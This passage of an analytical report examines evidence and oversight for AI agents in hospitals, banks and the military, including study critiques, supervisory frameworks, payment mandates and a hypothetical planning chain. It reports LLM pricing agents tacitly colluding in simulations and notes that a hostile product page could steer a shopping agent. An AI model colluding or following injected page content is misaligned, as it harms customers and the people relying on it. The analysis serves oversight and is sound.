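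The study counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the treatment the patient had received, which two senior clinicians had checked against guidelines. This measures agreement with good practice but can't show whether another treatment would have worked better. The researchers also excluded patients with incomplete information or a competing emergency, who are the most like the patient whose warfarin appears only in a scanned letter. Even among the tidier cases that remained, DeepSeek-R1 with the framework invented something in 10.9% and left something out in 14.7%.

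Yan and colleagues then enrolled 161 new cases between February and May 2025 and randomly assigned them to review with or without DeepSeek-R1's recommendation. Twelve physicians chose the right treatment 73.1% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists improved from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the experts' gains were not significant. These results are promising, but the physicians judged written cases rather than treating patients in an emergency room, so the study can't show whether anyone got treatment sooner or recovered better.

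The reported confidence interval also doesn't match the described design. According to the paper, one physician judged each case once, for a total of 161 decisions. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.86 should then run from roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The reported interval is 2.27 to 3.60, about what one would expect if all twelve physicians had judged all 161 cases, for 1,932 decisions. Either the description of the design is wrong or the result is much less certain than the reported interval suggests.

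### Why a screening system missed more patients on new data

Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system that reads routine clinical notes and flags patients who may need a cognitive assessment. The study used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. One agent reads the notes and decides whether to flag the patient. The other four improve its prompt. Two examine its mistakes and two use those findings to revise the prompt, repeating the process until the results reach a target.

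The system's sensitivity was 91% in a balanced test and 62% under what the hospital group calls real-world conditions, where 33% of patients had a cognitive concern. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), from the laboratory that built the system, attributes the fall to a "prevalence shift". That can't be the full explanation, because sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects, and adding healthy people to the group doesn't change it.

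HealthDay reports that the data also differed, with the 91% coming from the dataset the agents used to tune the prompt and the 62% from an independent one. The agents had repeatedly rewritten the prompt in response to errors on the first dataset, so it probably fitted the quirks of those notes.

A comparison with prompts written by human experts supports this. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, fell from 0.93 on the tuning data to 0.74 on the new data for the agents' prompt, but only from 0.87 to 0.81 for the experts' approach. The change in prevalence explains almost none of the agents' loss. A test with 62% sensitivity and 98% specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) would have an F1 of about 0.76 if half the patients had the condition, and about 0.75 if a third did.

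Concerns may also have been harder to detect in the new patients' records. The system did badly when a concern appeared only in a list of problems, with no description in the notes. The researchers told TechTarget, in *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, that they had expected lower sensitivity because the design is conservative, but a conservative design would lower sensitivity on both datasets.

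Some of the misses may not have been errors. An independent expert reviewed the cases in which the system had apparently missed a concern and found its reasoning appropriate in 44% of them. Of every 100 patients originally labelled as having a concern, the system flagged 62 and missed 38. If the patients in that 44% were all in fact healthy, about 17 of the 38 would be removed from the count, leaving 83 patients with a concern. Sensitivity would then be 62 out of 83, or about 75%, still far below 91%. The expert reviewed only disagreements, so any errors that the system and the first reviewers shared would remain.

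Even the 62% figure comes from old notes. According to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor*, no clinic is using the system yet.

### How prevalence changes what an alarm means

Prevalence does affect how often a positive result is right, which doctors call the positive predictive value. If $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $p$ is prevalence, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

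The share of a test's positives that are correct depends on how many of the patients are ill, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients and 500 are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its positives are correct. If only 50 are ill, it flags 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones, so only 32% of its positives are correct.

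CLAI argues that clinicians can trust the screening system's flags because its specificity is 98%, but the share of flags that are right also depends on how common concerns are. If 33% of patients have a concern, about 94% of flags would be right, compared with only 62% if 5% do. Even at 33% prevalence, about one in six unflagged patients would have a concern, so a hospital shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

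The same arithmetic applies to the checker in the medicines system. Suppose 1% of the hospital's 2,000 daily orders contain a dangerous interaction, and the checker has 90% sensitivity and specificity. It would stop 18 of the 20 dangerous orders along with 198 harmless ones, and pharmacists would soon learn that an alarm is usually false. A laboratory test in which half the orders are dangerous would not reveal this problem.

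### Silent and supervised use at Beth Israel Deaconess

AMIE's trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran from April to November 2025. One hundred patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. The version tested is a single agent that takes a patient through five phases, from introductions to possible diagnoses. The patient's clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses.

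A supervising physician watched each conversation live over a video call and had to step in if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, or a potential clinical error, or if the patient asked to stop. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they made remarks to three patients. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

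No conversations were stopped out of 100, but the true rate of stopped conversations could be as high as about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped conversations if everyone had taken part. The patients were also a selected group, since the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and emergencies, and everyone needed a computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients and knew that someone was watching. This level of supervision is a good way to find problems, but it requires one doctor per conversation and saves no labour.

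The study also included something close to a silent trial. AMIE wrote a treatment plan for each patient, and the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the clinician. Physicians then compared AMIE's plans and diagnoses with those from the appointments, without being told which were AMIE's.

| What the evaluators rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the list of diagnoses | No significant difference (p = 0.6) |
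| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference (p = 1.0) |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better (p = 0.003) |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better (p = 0.004) |

A non-significant difference among 98 patients doesn't prove that AMIE is as good as a clinician. The comparison also favoured the clinicians, who could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's own list, though in 16 of 60 surveys they reported that they hadn't had time to read it. And the evaluators could often tell the sources apart. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

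AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. Some of the agreement could therefore come from AMIE's influence on the clinician, which a fully silent trial would rule out.

Everyone in the study talked to AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE improved care. Clinicians found it helpful in 75% of the cases where they had read the material, and thought it had changed or probably changed what they did in 57%. A randomised trial would be needed to show whether those changes were good for patients.

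Oxford University Hospitals planned something closer to supervised use of a team of agents. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action*, an announcement from late 2025, describes three agents that summarise a cancer patient's chart, determine the stage of the disease and draft a treatment plan for a panel of specialists to review. An evaluation and pilot were due in early 2026, before any use in live care. The panel already meets to debate each patient's case, so its review is a fairly strong check as long as members read more than the summary.

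### Randomised trials

Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results is probably due to the system. Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as death, have many causes besides the model, while those that are easy to link to a model may matter less.

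*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations in which 802 US adults used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. One group used an agent that followed a set sequence of preparation steps, and the other used the same model with a minimal prompt. Afterwards, 73.8% of the first group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the second. Because both groups used the same model and there was no group without AI, the trial tested only the effect of the prompt.

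Clinicians also rated a sample of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients'. A hospital that measured only satisfaction could easily miss poor medical content. Exclusions after randomisation also weaken the result, because the researchers kept only 46% of the structured agent's conversations and 37% of the control group's.

The Kenyan trial measured patient outcomes. It tested AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn of possible errors. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, OpenAI reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* then randomised 103 clinical officers, who see patients much as nurse practitioners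 do, to work with or without it. They treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to ReachMD. Documentation and treatment planning improved, but patients did no better over those two weeks.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 more, and it would be wider after accounting for each clinician treating many patients. If 16% fewer errors led to 16% fewer failures, a trial would need about 55,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, because failures are rare. Fourteen days is also a short follow-up. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a probable heart defect in an infant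 she would otherwise have sent home. A benefit like that might take months to appear in the figures.

AI Consult seems to improve clinicians' work on paper but to have at most a small short-term effect on patients. Fewer errors in a benchmark may therefore not mean healthier patients. Google and Included Health, a US provider of virtual care, are running a larger test, a nationwide randomised study that Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described as ongoing in 2026.

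None of these randomised trials used a multi-agent system in live care, so there is no comparable evidence on whether such systems help or harm patients.

### Prescribing with limited autonomy

Utah began a pilot of AI-supported prescribing around the start of 2026. Handler notes that it raises questions about clinicians' judgement and liability. A pilot like this can test what no supervised study can, such as whether a system passes difficult cases to a person when nobody is watching each one. It would have to handle a great many prescriptions before it could show that rare errors are rare enough.

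If the hospital wanted to give the medicines system some autonomy, repeat prescriptions would be the natural place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. If the hospital will accept at most one seriously wrong renewal in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 checked renewals in a row without a serious error, by the same calculation as for the one-ward release. At 200 renewals a day, that would take five months. The hospital would also need a rule for new information, since a renewal that was safe last month may be dangerous after another clinic prescribes warfarin.

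### How many hospitals use agents

Hospitals are adopting agents without waiting for the trials. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisation had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals and benefits if they worry about agents. The figures don't distinguish agents that book appointments from those that affect treatment, and they don't count multi-agent systems.

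In answer to another question, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. If that is roughly right, many hospitals don't have a full list of the agents they run, and the 28% could be too low. Tools can easily come into use without approval. In Ontario in 2024, a meeting assistant joined a call between hospital physicians through an old calendar invitation. Nobody had decided to use it, so it hadn't been tested for medical use. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

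### Approving a system that will change

Regulators approve a medical device in a particular form, but a system built on language models rarely keeps the same form for long. In the AMIE study, for example, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, and they may be right. But the switch left only 50 patients per model, so although no conversations were stopped, the true rate of stopped conversations could be as high as 6% for each model.

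In the United States, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Handler reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled looser oversight of some of this software around the start of 2026, which leaves more of the testing to developers and hospitals. A system that sent drug orders itself would probably not qualify for the exemption. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, but that total covers AI of every kind and gives little information about agents.

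For devices that do need approval, US law since 2022 has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the maker's planned changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks it could bring. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan need a new review.

A plan like this suits a change that the maker can describe in advance. For the medicines system, it might allow a new model for the record agent if the agent finds at least as many medicines as before in a fixed set of difficult records, including scanned letters, and the whole system stops at least as many planted errors. If each of the four agents got a new model twice a year at different times, the hospital would have to test the whole system eight times a year. No sensible plan would cover letting the drafting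 agent send orders without a pharmacist's check, because the earlier evidence depended on that check.

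## Approving agents in banks and markets

A bank usually decides for itself whether to use new software, and government examiners later inspect how it decided, whereas a regulator decides whether a medical device can go on sale. Banks developed their procedure for statistical models such as credit scores, and now have to apply it to agents, which take actions. Finance and banking already account for 44% of the systems in the production study.

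Suppose a bank wants to use three agents to help it accept new business customers. A document agent reads a company's registration papers and lists its owners. A screening agent compares those names with sanctions lists, and a drafting agent writes a risk assessment for a compliance officer to sign. If the document agent misses an owner, nothing in its list will show the other two agents that a name is missing, and the bank may open an account for someone the law bars it from serving.

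### How a bank admits a model

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in April 2026, describes the usual controls. The table applies them to a credit score and to the invented agents.

| Control | Credit-scoring model | Onboarding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One entry with its purpose, data and known weaknesses | An entry for each agent and one for the team, with models, prompts, tools and permissions |
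| Independent validation | Experts who did not build it test its assumptions and compare its predictions with real defaults | Testers with no stake in the launch run old customer files whose owners they already know |
| Limits | Loans below a fixed size, to the kinds of borrower in the test data | Domestic companies only, and no power to open an account |
| Monitoring | Actual defaults against predicted ones | Owners that the agents missed and a later check found |
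| Named owner | The head of lending | The head of onboarding, who can switch the system off |

Validation depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. How much work they do depends on how many decisions rely on the model and what those decisions are for. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation is complete, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely.

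Credit scores are fairly easy to monitor because borrowers eventually repay or default. If a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 20 defaults. Chance alone would seldom produce more than 29, so 35 would be a reason to rebuild the model. This calculation assumes that defaults are independent, which they are not in a recession. The onboarding agents' errors are harder to detect because a file with a missed owner looks the same as a complete one. To find them, the bank would need staff to recheck a random sample of files using the original documents. If they found no missed owner in 300 files, the bank could be 95% confident that the agents miss an owner in fewer than about 1% of files.

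The guidance also recommends assessing models together, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. This advice suits teams of agents, because each agent could pass its own validation while the team fails at a handoff that no validation tested.

### Where agents strain the procedure

A credit-scoring model processes its inputs the same way each time, whereas an agent plans its own steps. An agent that can choose among four tools at each of ten steps has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences, which is too many for a validator to review. Validating what the agents are permitted to do is more practical.

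In a framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, suggests ranking a system by the consequences of failure, how much power it has and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document who or what can invoke an agent, which systems it can reach and which events should suspend it.

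A bank can also check each action before it takes effect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with financial firms on a design for this called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. A checkpoint compares each action with the agent's mandate and risk limits and records the result. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tested it in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. Such a checkpoint would stop the onboarding agents from opening an account, but it would not detect the missing owner, because listing too few names breaks no limit.

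Model updates also complicate validation. Suppose a full validation takes eight weeks and the supplier releases a new model every thirteen. A bank that validates every release will spend eight of every thirteen weeks using a model that the supplier has already replaced, provided the supplier keeps it running. Without a fixed version, the bank may be using a system that nobody there has tested. The OCC framework suggests varying validation according to how quickly a system changes and how much it depends on continuously updated models. A bank could also agree on a change plan in advance, as medical device makers do.

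Validation is even harder when a bank buys the system, because the supplier may not disclose its code, data or methods. Under the interagency guidance, which was written for conventional models, the bank should still understand how a purchased model works and keep checking its results. With a large language model, the bank can realistically do only the checking well. It can test the model on its own customer files, but it cannot examine the training data to find out why the model misreads a particular kind of ownership chart.

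### What supervisors have said

The US model-risk guidance issued in April 2026, which replaced guidance from 2011, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks still have to manage the risk of excluded systems. The same text expects them to set controls through their general risk management, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices. American Banker's *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the hardest part themselves.

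The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. The framework uses "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply that a system exceeds human ability. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but a bank that cannot answer its examiner's questions is likely to have a difficult inspection, so the framework may still affect what banks do.

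State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal agencies have (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerages, discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 2025 (Debevoise, 2025, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*). Those risks include agents going beyond what the user intended and disclosing sensitive information. *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* (Deschamps Marquis) says that FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.

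The UK has so far relied mostly on existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, in force since May 2024, require larger banks to keep an inventory of their models and validate them independently, but the authority did not write the principles with agents in mind. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan additional rules for AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are now pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and that US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These details come from unnamed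 sources, so they are better evidence of what worries supervisors than of what they will require.

Singapore has the most explicit timetable. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions must answer for AI that outside companies build or run for them. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. The runtime checkpoints are separate from these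 guidelines and, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses, are not a supervisory expectation.

### Deployments that banks have described

Engineers from JPMorgan's private bank presented a clearly multi-agent system, Ask David, at a 2025 conference held by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The system answers questions about investment products. An orchestrator interprets the question and assigns parts of it to workers. One queries databases, another searches documents such as meeting notes, and a third runs the bank's analytical models. Another model call checks the answer before the user receives it. The engineers kept human experts involved because a wrong answer could affect large investments. The system informs advisers and does not trade, so the adviser remains responsible for the recommendation.

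Goldman Sachs has a project closer to the invented onboarding system. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in February 2026 that the bank had spent six months working with Anthropic's engineers on agents to account for trades and to vet and onboard clients. The work was at an early stage, and the faster onboarding he described was still an expectation. He did not give enough detail to establish whether several agents share the work in each process.

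BNY, a bank that holds and administers assets for other institutions, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers. Some repair weaknesses in code, subject to a manager's approval, and others validate payment instructions. Many copies of one agent can run at once, but each copy works for a particular team, so none has broad access to the bank's data. This is a good use of least privilege, but the agents appear to do separate jobs rather than work together.

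None of the three accounts compares the agents' error rate with that of the process they replace. Much of the sector's AI use is more modest. FINRA found that brokerages use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract data, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

Banks already have a useful practice for supervising agents, the "maker-checker" rule, under which one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. If a bank gave both jobs to agents running on the same model, it would still formally follow the rule, but the rule would lose some of its value because both agents could make the same mistake.

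### Simulations of trading agents

Each firm's trading agent may behave sensibly while the agents together move prices, and validation inside one bank cannot detect this. Researchers have looked for two kinds of collective behaviour: herding, in which traders copy one another, and tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement.

Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). In the standard design, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and participants trade one after another. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. If the market puts the chance of the high value at $p$, a trader with a good signal should raise that estimate to

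$$\frac{0.7p}{0.7p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.8$, the price is 80. A good signal raises the trader's estimate to about 90%, so the trader should buy. A bad signal lowers it to about 63%, so the trader should sell, no matter how many others have bought. Copying the crowd is therefore a mistake in this version, and the models made it less often than human participants had. However, the models could be led to herd in versions where herding was profitable.

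This is mildly reassuring, but each trader in the experiment received a separate signal. In a live market, many agents may read the same company report with the same model and reach the same view. Suppose ten funds each have a 30% chance of selling after a piece of news. If they decide independently, the chance that at least eight sell is about 0.16%. If they all follow one model's reading, it is 30%. Real markets fall somewhere between these extremes, but the experiment provides little evidence of where.

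The best-known evidence on tacit collusion concerns retail pricing rather than trading on exchanges. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and sales but could not message each other. They soon charged more than competition would normally allow, and small changes in the wording of their prompts strongly affected how much more they charged.

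Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a round at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 9 once, then 2 a round after the rival responds. Over three rounds, holding the price earns 15 and undercutting earns 13, so a seller that expects its rival to respond this way has a reason to keep its price high.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar result in a simulated financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their traders sustained unusually high profits without communicating, but they were reinforcement learning algorithms rather than language models. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) used language models in a simulated stock market with an order book. The models largely followed whatever strategy their prompts assigned, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible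 prices. Similar instructions could therefore be as dangerous as similar models.

These results come from simulations with few participants, stable rules and repeated encounters between the same agents, so they do not measure the risk in a live market. A large stock exchange has thousands of participants, most of whom cannot tell who is on the other side of a trade, which makes it hard to punish a rival that stops colluding. The results on collusion probably apply better to markets where a few dealers repeatedly quote prices to the same customers. They justify monitoring those markets but do not show that agents there are colluding.

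For a single firm, the most useful safeguards are the limits it already places on people, such as caps on position size and daily losses. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. Ordinary software should enforce the caps, because an agent can send many orders before a person has read the first.

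### How an agent proves it may pay

The main problem with payments is proving what the customer authorised. A card payment normally relies on the customer to enter details or approve the purchase. If an agent does this instead, the shop cannot easily distinguish it from a thief's program, and the bank cannot tell whether the customer wanted the item.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. For example, a customer might ask an agent to buy running shoes for up to £90 within a week.

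1. If the customer will not be present for the purchase, they sign an intent mandate in advance, which sets out the item, the price limit and the expiry date.
2. The agent finds a pair for £84, and the shop signs a record of the exact basket.
3. If the customer is present, they sign that basket too, which creates a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was there.

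Any later change to a signed record invalidates the signature, so the parties to a dispute have firm evidence of what the customer authorised. That evidence does not show whether the agent bought what the customer wanted. If the agent buys the wrong shoes for £84, the intent mandate proves only that the customer allowed a purchase of that kind. A hostile product page could also steer the agent to a bad purchase within the limit.

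Card networks added their own checks in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token that stands in for the card number, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it.

Many financial institutions have no terms or channels for customers' agents, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a shared "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. In the meantime, its head, Chia Der Jiun, has warned customers not to give agents their login details (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*). A login usually lets an agent do almost anything the customer can, whereas a mandate can limit it to a specific purchase, such as one pair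 of shoes.

### Consistency and dependence on a few models

The OCC argues that agents can help banks serve customers faster and more consistently, detect more fraud and free skilled staff for harder work. Consistency is valuable in onboarding, where two employees may treat the same ownership chart differently. But when many banks use the same model, they also share its mistakes. A model that misreads one kind of chart could let the same hidden owner pass checks at dozens of banks, whereas an employee who makes that mistake affects only one bank's files.

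In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that firms might take similar positions and then react alike under stress. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, the three most common outside suppliers of models accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms named. That figure predates most current agents, so it is at best a rough guide to how concentrated supply is now.

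Products from different vendors may run on the same developer's model, so a bank's inventory should record the underlying model as well as the vendor. Otherwise, a bank that buys its onboarding agents from one company and its fraud checks from another may believe the two systems are independent when both rely on the same model and would fail together. EU supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers for finance in November 2025. It had 19 companies, including the large cloud providers, but none whose main business is language models.

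A second model reduces the danger of an outage, but it needs its own validation, and its errors may still overlap with the first model's. The bank also needs to know how it would manage without either model. It could test this by switching the onboarding agents off for a day and having staff do the work. If 200 applications arrive each day and staff can process only 60, the backlog grows by 140 a day. The bank then has to decide, before a real outage, which customers can wait.

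## Adopting agents in the military

An armed force writes its own requirements for agents, then buys, tests and uses them, and it can classify the results, whereas a bank that deploys agents has to satisfy an outside examiner. Agents therefore reach military users through orders from senior leaders and contracts with suppliers, and outsiders learn much more about system rollouts than about error rates.

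### The 2026 US strategy

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on 9 January that ordered the whole department to become "AI-first". It created seven projects, each with a single accountable leader, and required a first demonstration to users within six months. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Enterprise Agents covers office work, and GenAI.mil gives about three million staff access to commercial models.

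The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow adoption. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. A blocker could be a duplicated form or a safety test, so this waiver power doesn't amount to abolishing tests. However, the strategy calls for measures of speed, usage and mission impact, but doesn't call for an error rate. A classified annex covers further initiatives.

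The department also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The invented bank's eight-week validation would take longer than that, so the department would have to test faster or start using a model before testing was complete.

### Documented use and announced aims

Use is best documented for GenAI.mil, which the Department of War launched with Google's Gemini (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the department later added ChatGPT and Grok, and that the platform's version of Gemini may handle sensitive information below the secret level. In June 2026 the department reported that over 1.6 million people had used the platform in six months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents.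 If they wrote 50 million prompts, each person averaged about 31, or little more than one a week.

Many of those agents presumably come from a tool the department introduced in *Launch of Agent Designer*. The tool lets staff with no coding experience build an assistant that, for example, drafts a report after an exercise. The count doesn't show how many of these assistants run in a loop or how many are still in use.

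More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control programme built on Palantir's software (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). During the Iran war, technical experts sat with operators at Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). These accounts establish that people use AI tools in live operations, but not how accurate the tools are or whether several agents share the work.

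The clearest multi-agent designs are still mostly plans. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It promises rigorous testing but gives no results. DefenseScoop (2025) reported a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system from Scale AI and its partners for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate war games and refine plans. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon raised another Scale AI contract from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, which is good evidence of demand but not of performance. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI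 agents for network operations*, reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of agents, though this is a list of roles and not yet a working team.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most informative public tests are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which people and AI tools propose plans for the same simulated battles. The published accounts don't describe how the tools work internally, so they are weak evidence about teams of agents.

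In the second experiment, people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the tools' options would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University reported that the software was about as accurate as people overall, and that in one case, one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

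Generating options faster doesn't necessarily speed up decisions, because someone still has to check them. If an officer needs three minutes to check each option, staff working without the tools take 25 minutes, 16 to write three options and nine to check them. Checking the tools' ten options takes 30 minutes. The headquarters would therefore be slower with the tools unless it checked fewer options or checked them less carefully. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more than any staff could read.

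British and Canadian operators joined the third experiment, which tested tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48% of those that people wrote. The Air Force did not publish a full set of scores for the other tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several caveats from the colonel in charge. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, and the winning company had first reformatted all the briefing material for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

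The only specific error that officials described after the second experiment involved weather. The third experiment largely left weather out, and people announced closed airfields or delays by hand, so the 97% figure isn't evidence that developers have fixed that fault. For Britain and Canada, the experiment is evidence of joint testing, not of adoption.

### A planning workflow, step by step

Suppose enemy troops are firing on convoys from a village, and a headquarters wants to open the road that runs past it. Four agents share the staff work.

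1. **Gathering reports.** Three days ago a patrol reported that the residents had left. The reporting agent writes "village empty" and omits the date.
2. **Generating options.** The options agent proposes three plans, two of which involve shelling buildings. It also assumes that the road must be open by morning, although the commander never set a deadline.
3. **Simulating them.** The simulation agent builds its model from the summary, so the model contains no civilians. It runs each plan 1,000 times and reports no civilian casualties.
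4. **Drafting orders.** The orders agent writes an order with a target and a time. It can't add "if the residents have not returned", because nothing it received mentions the possibility.

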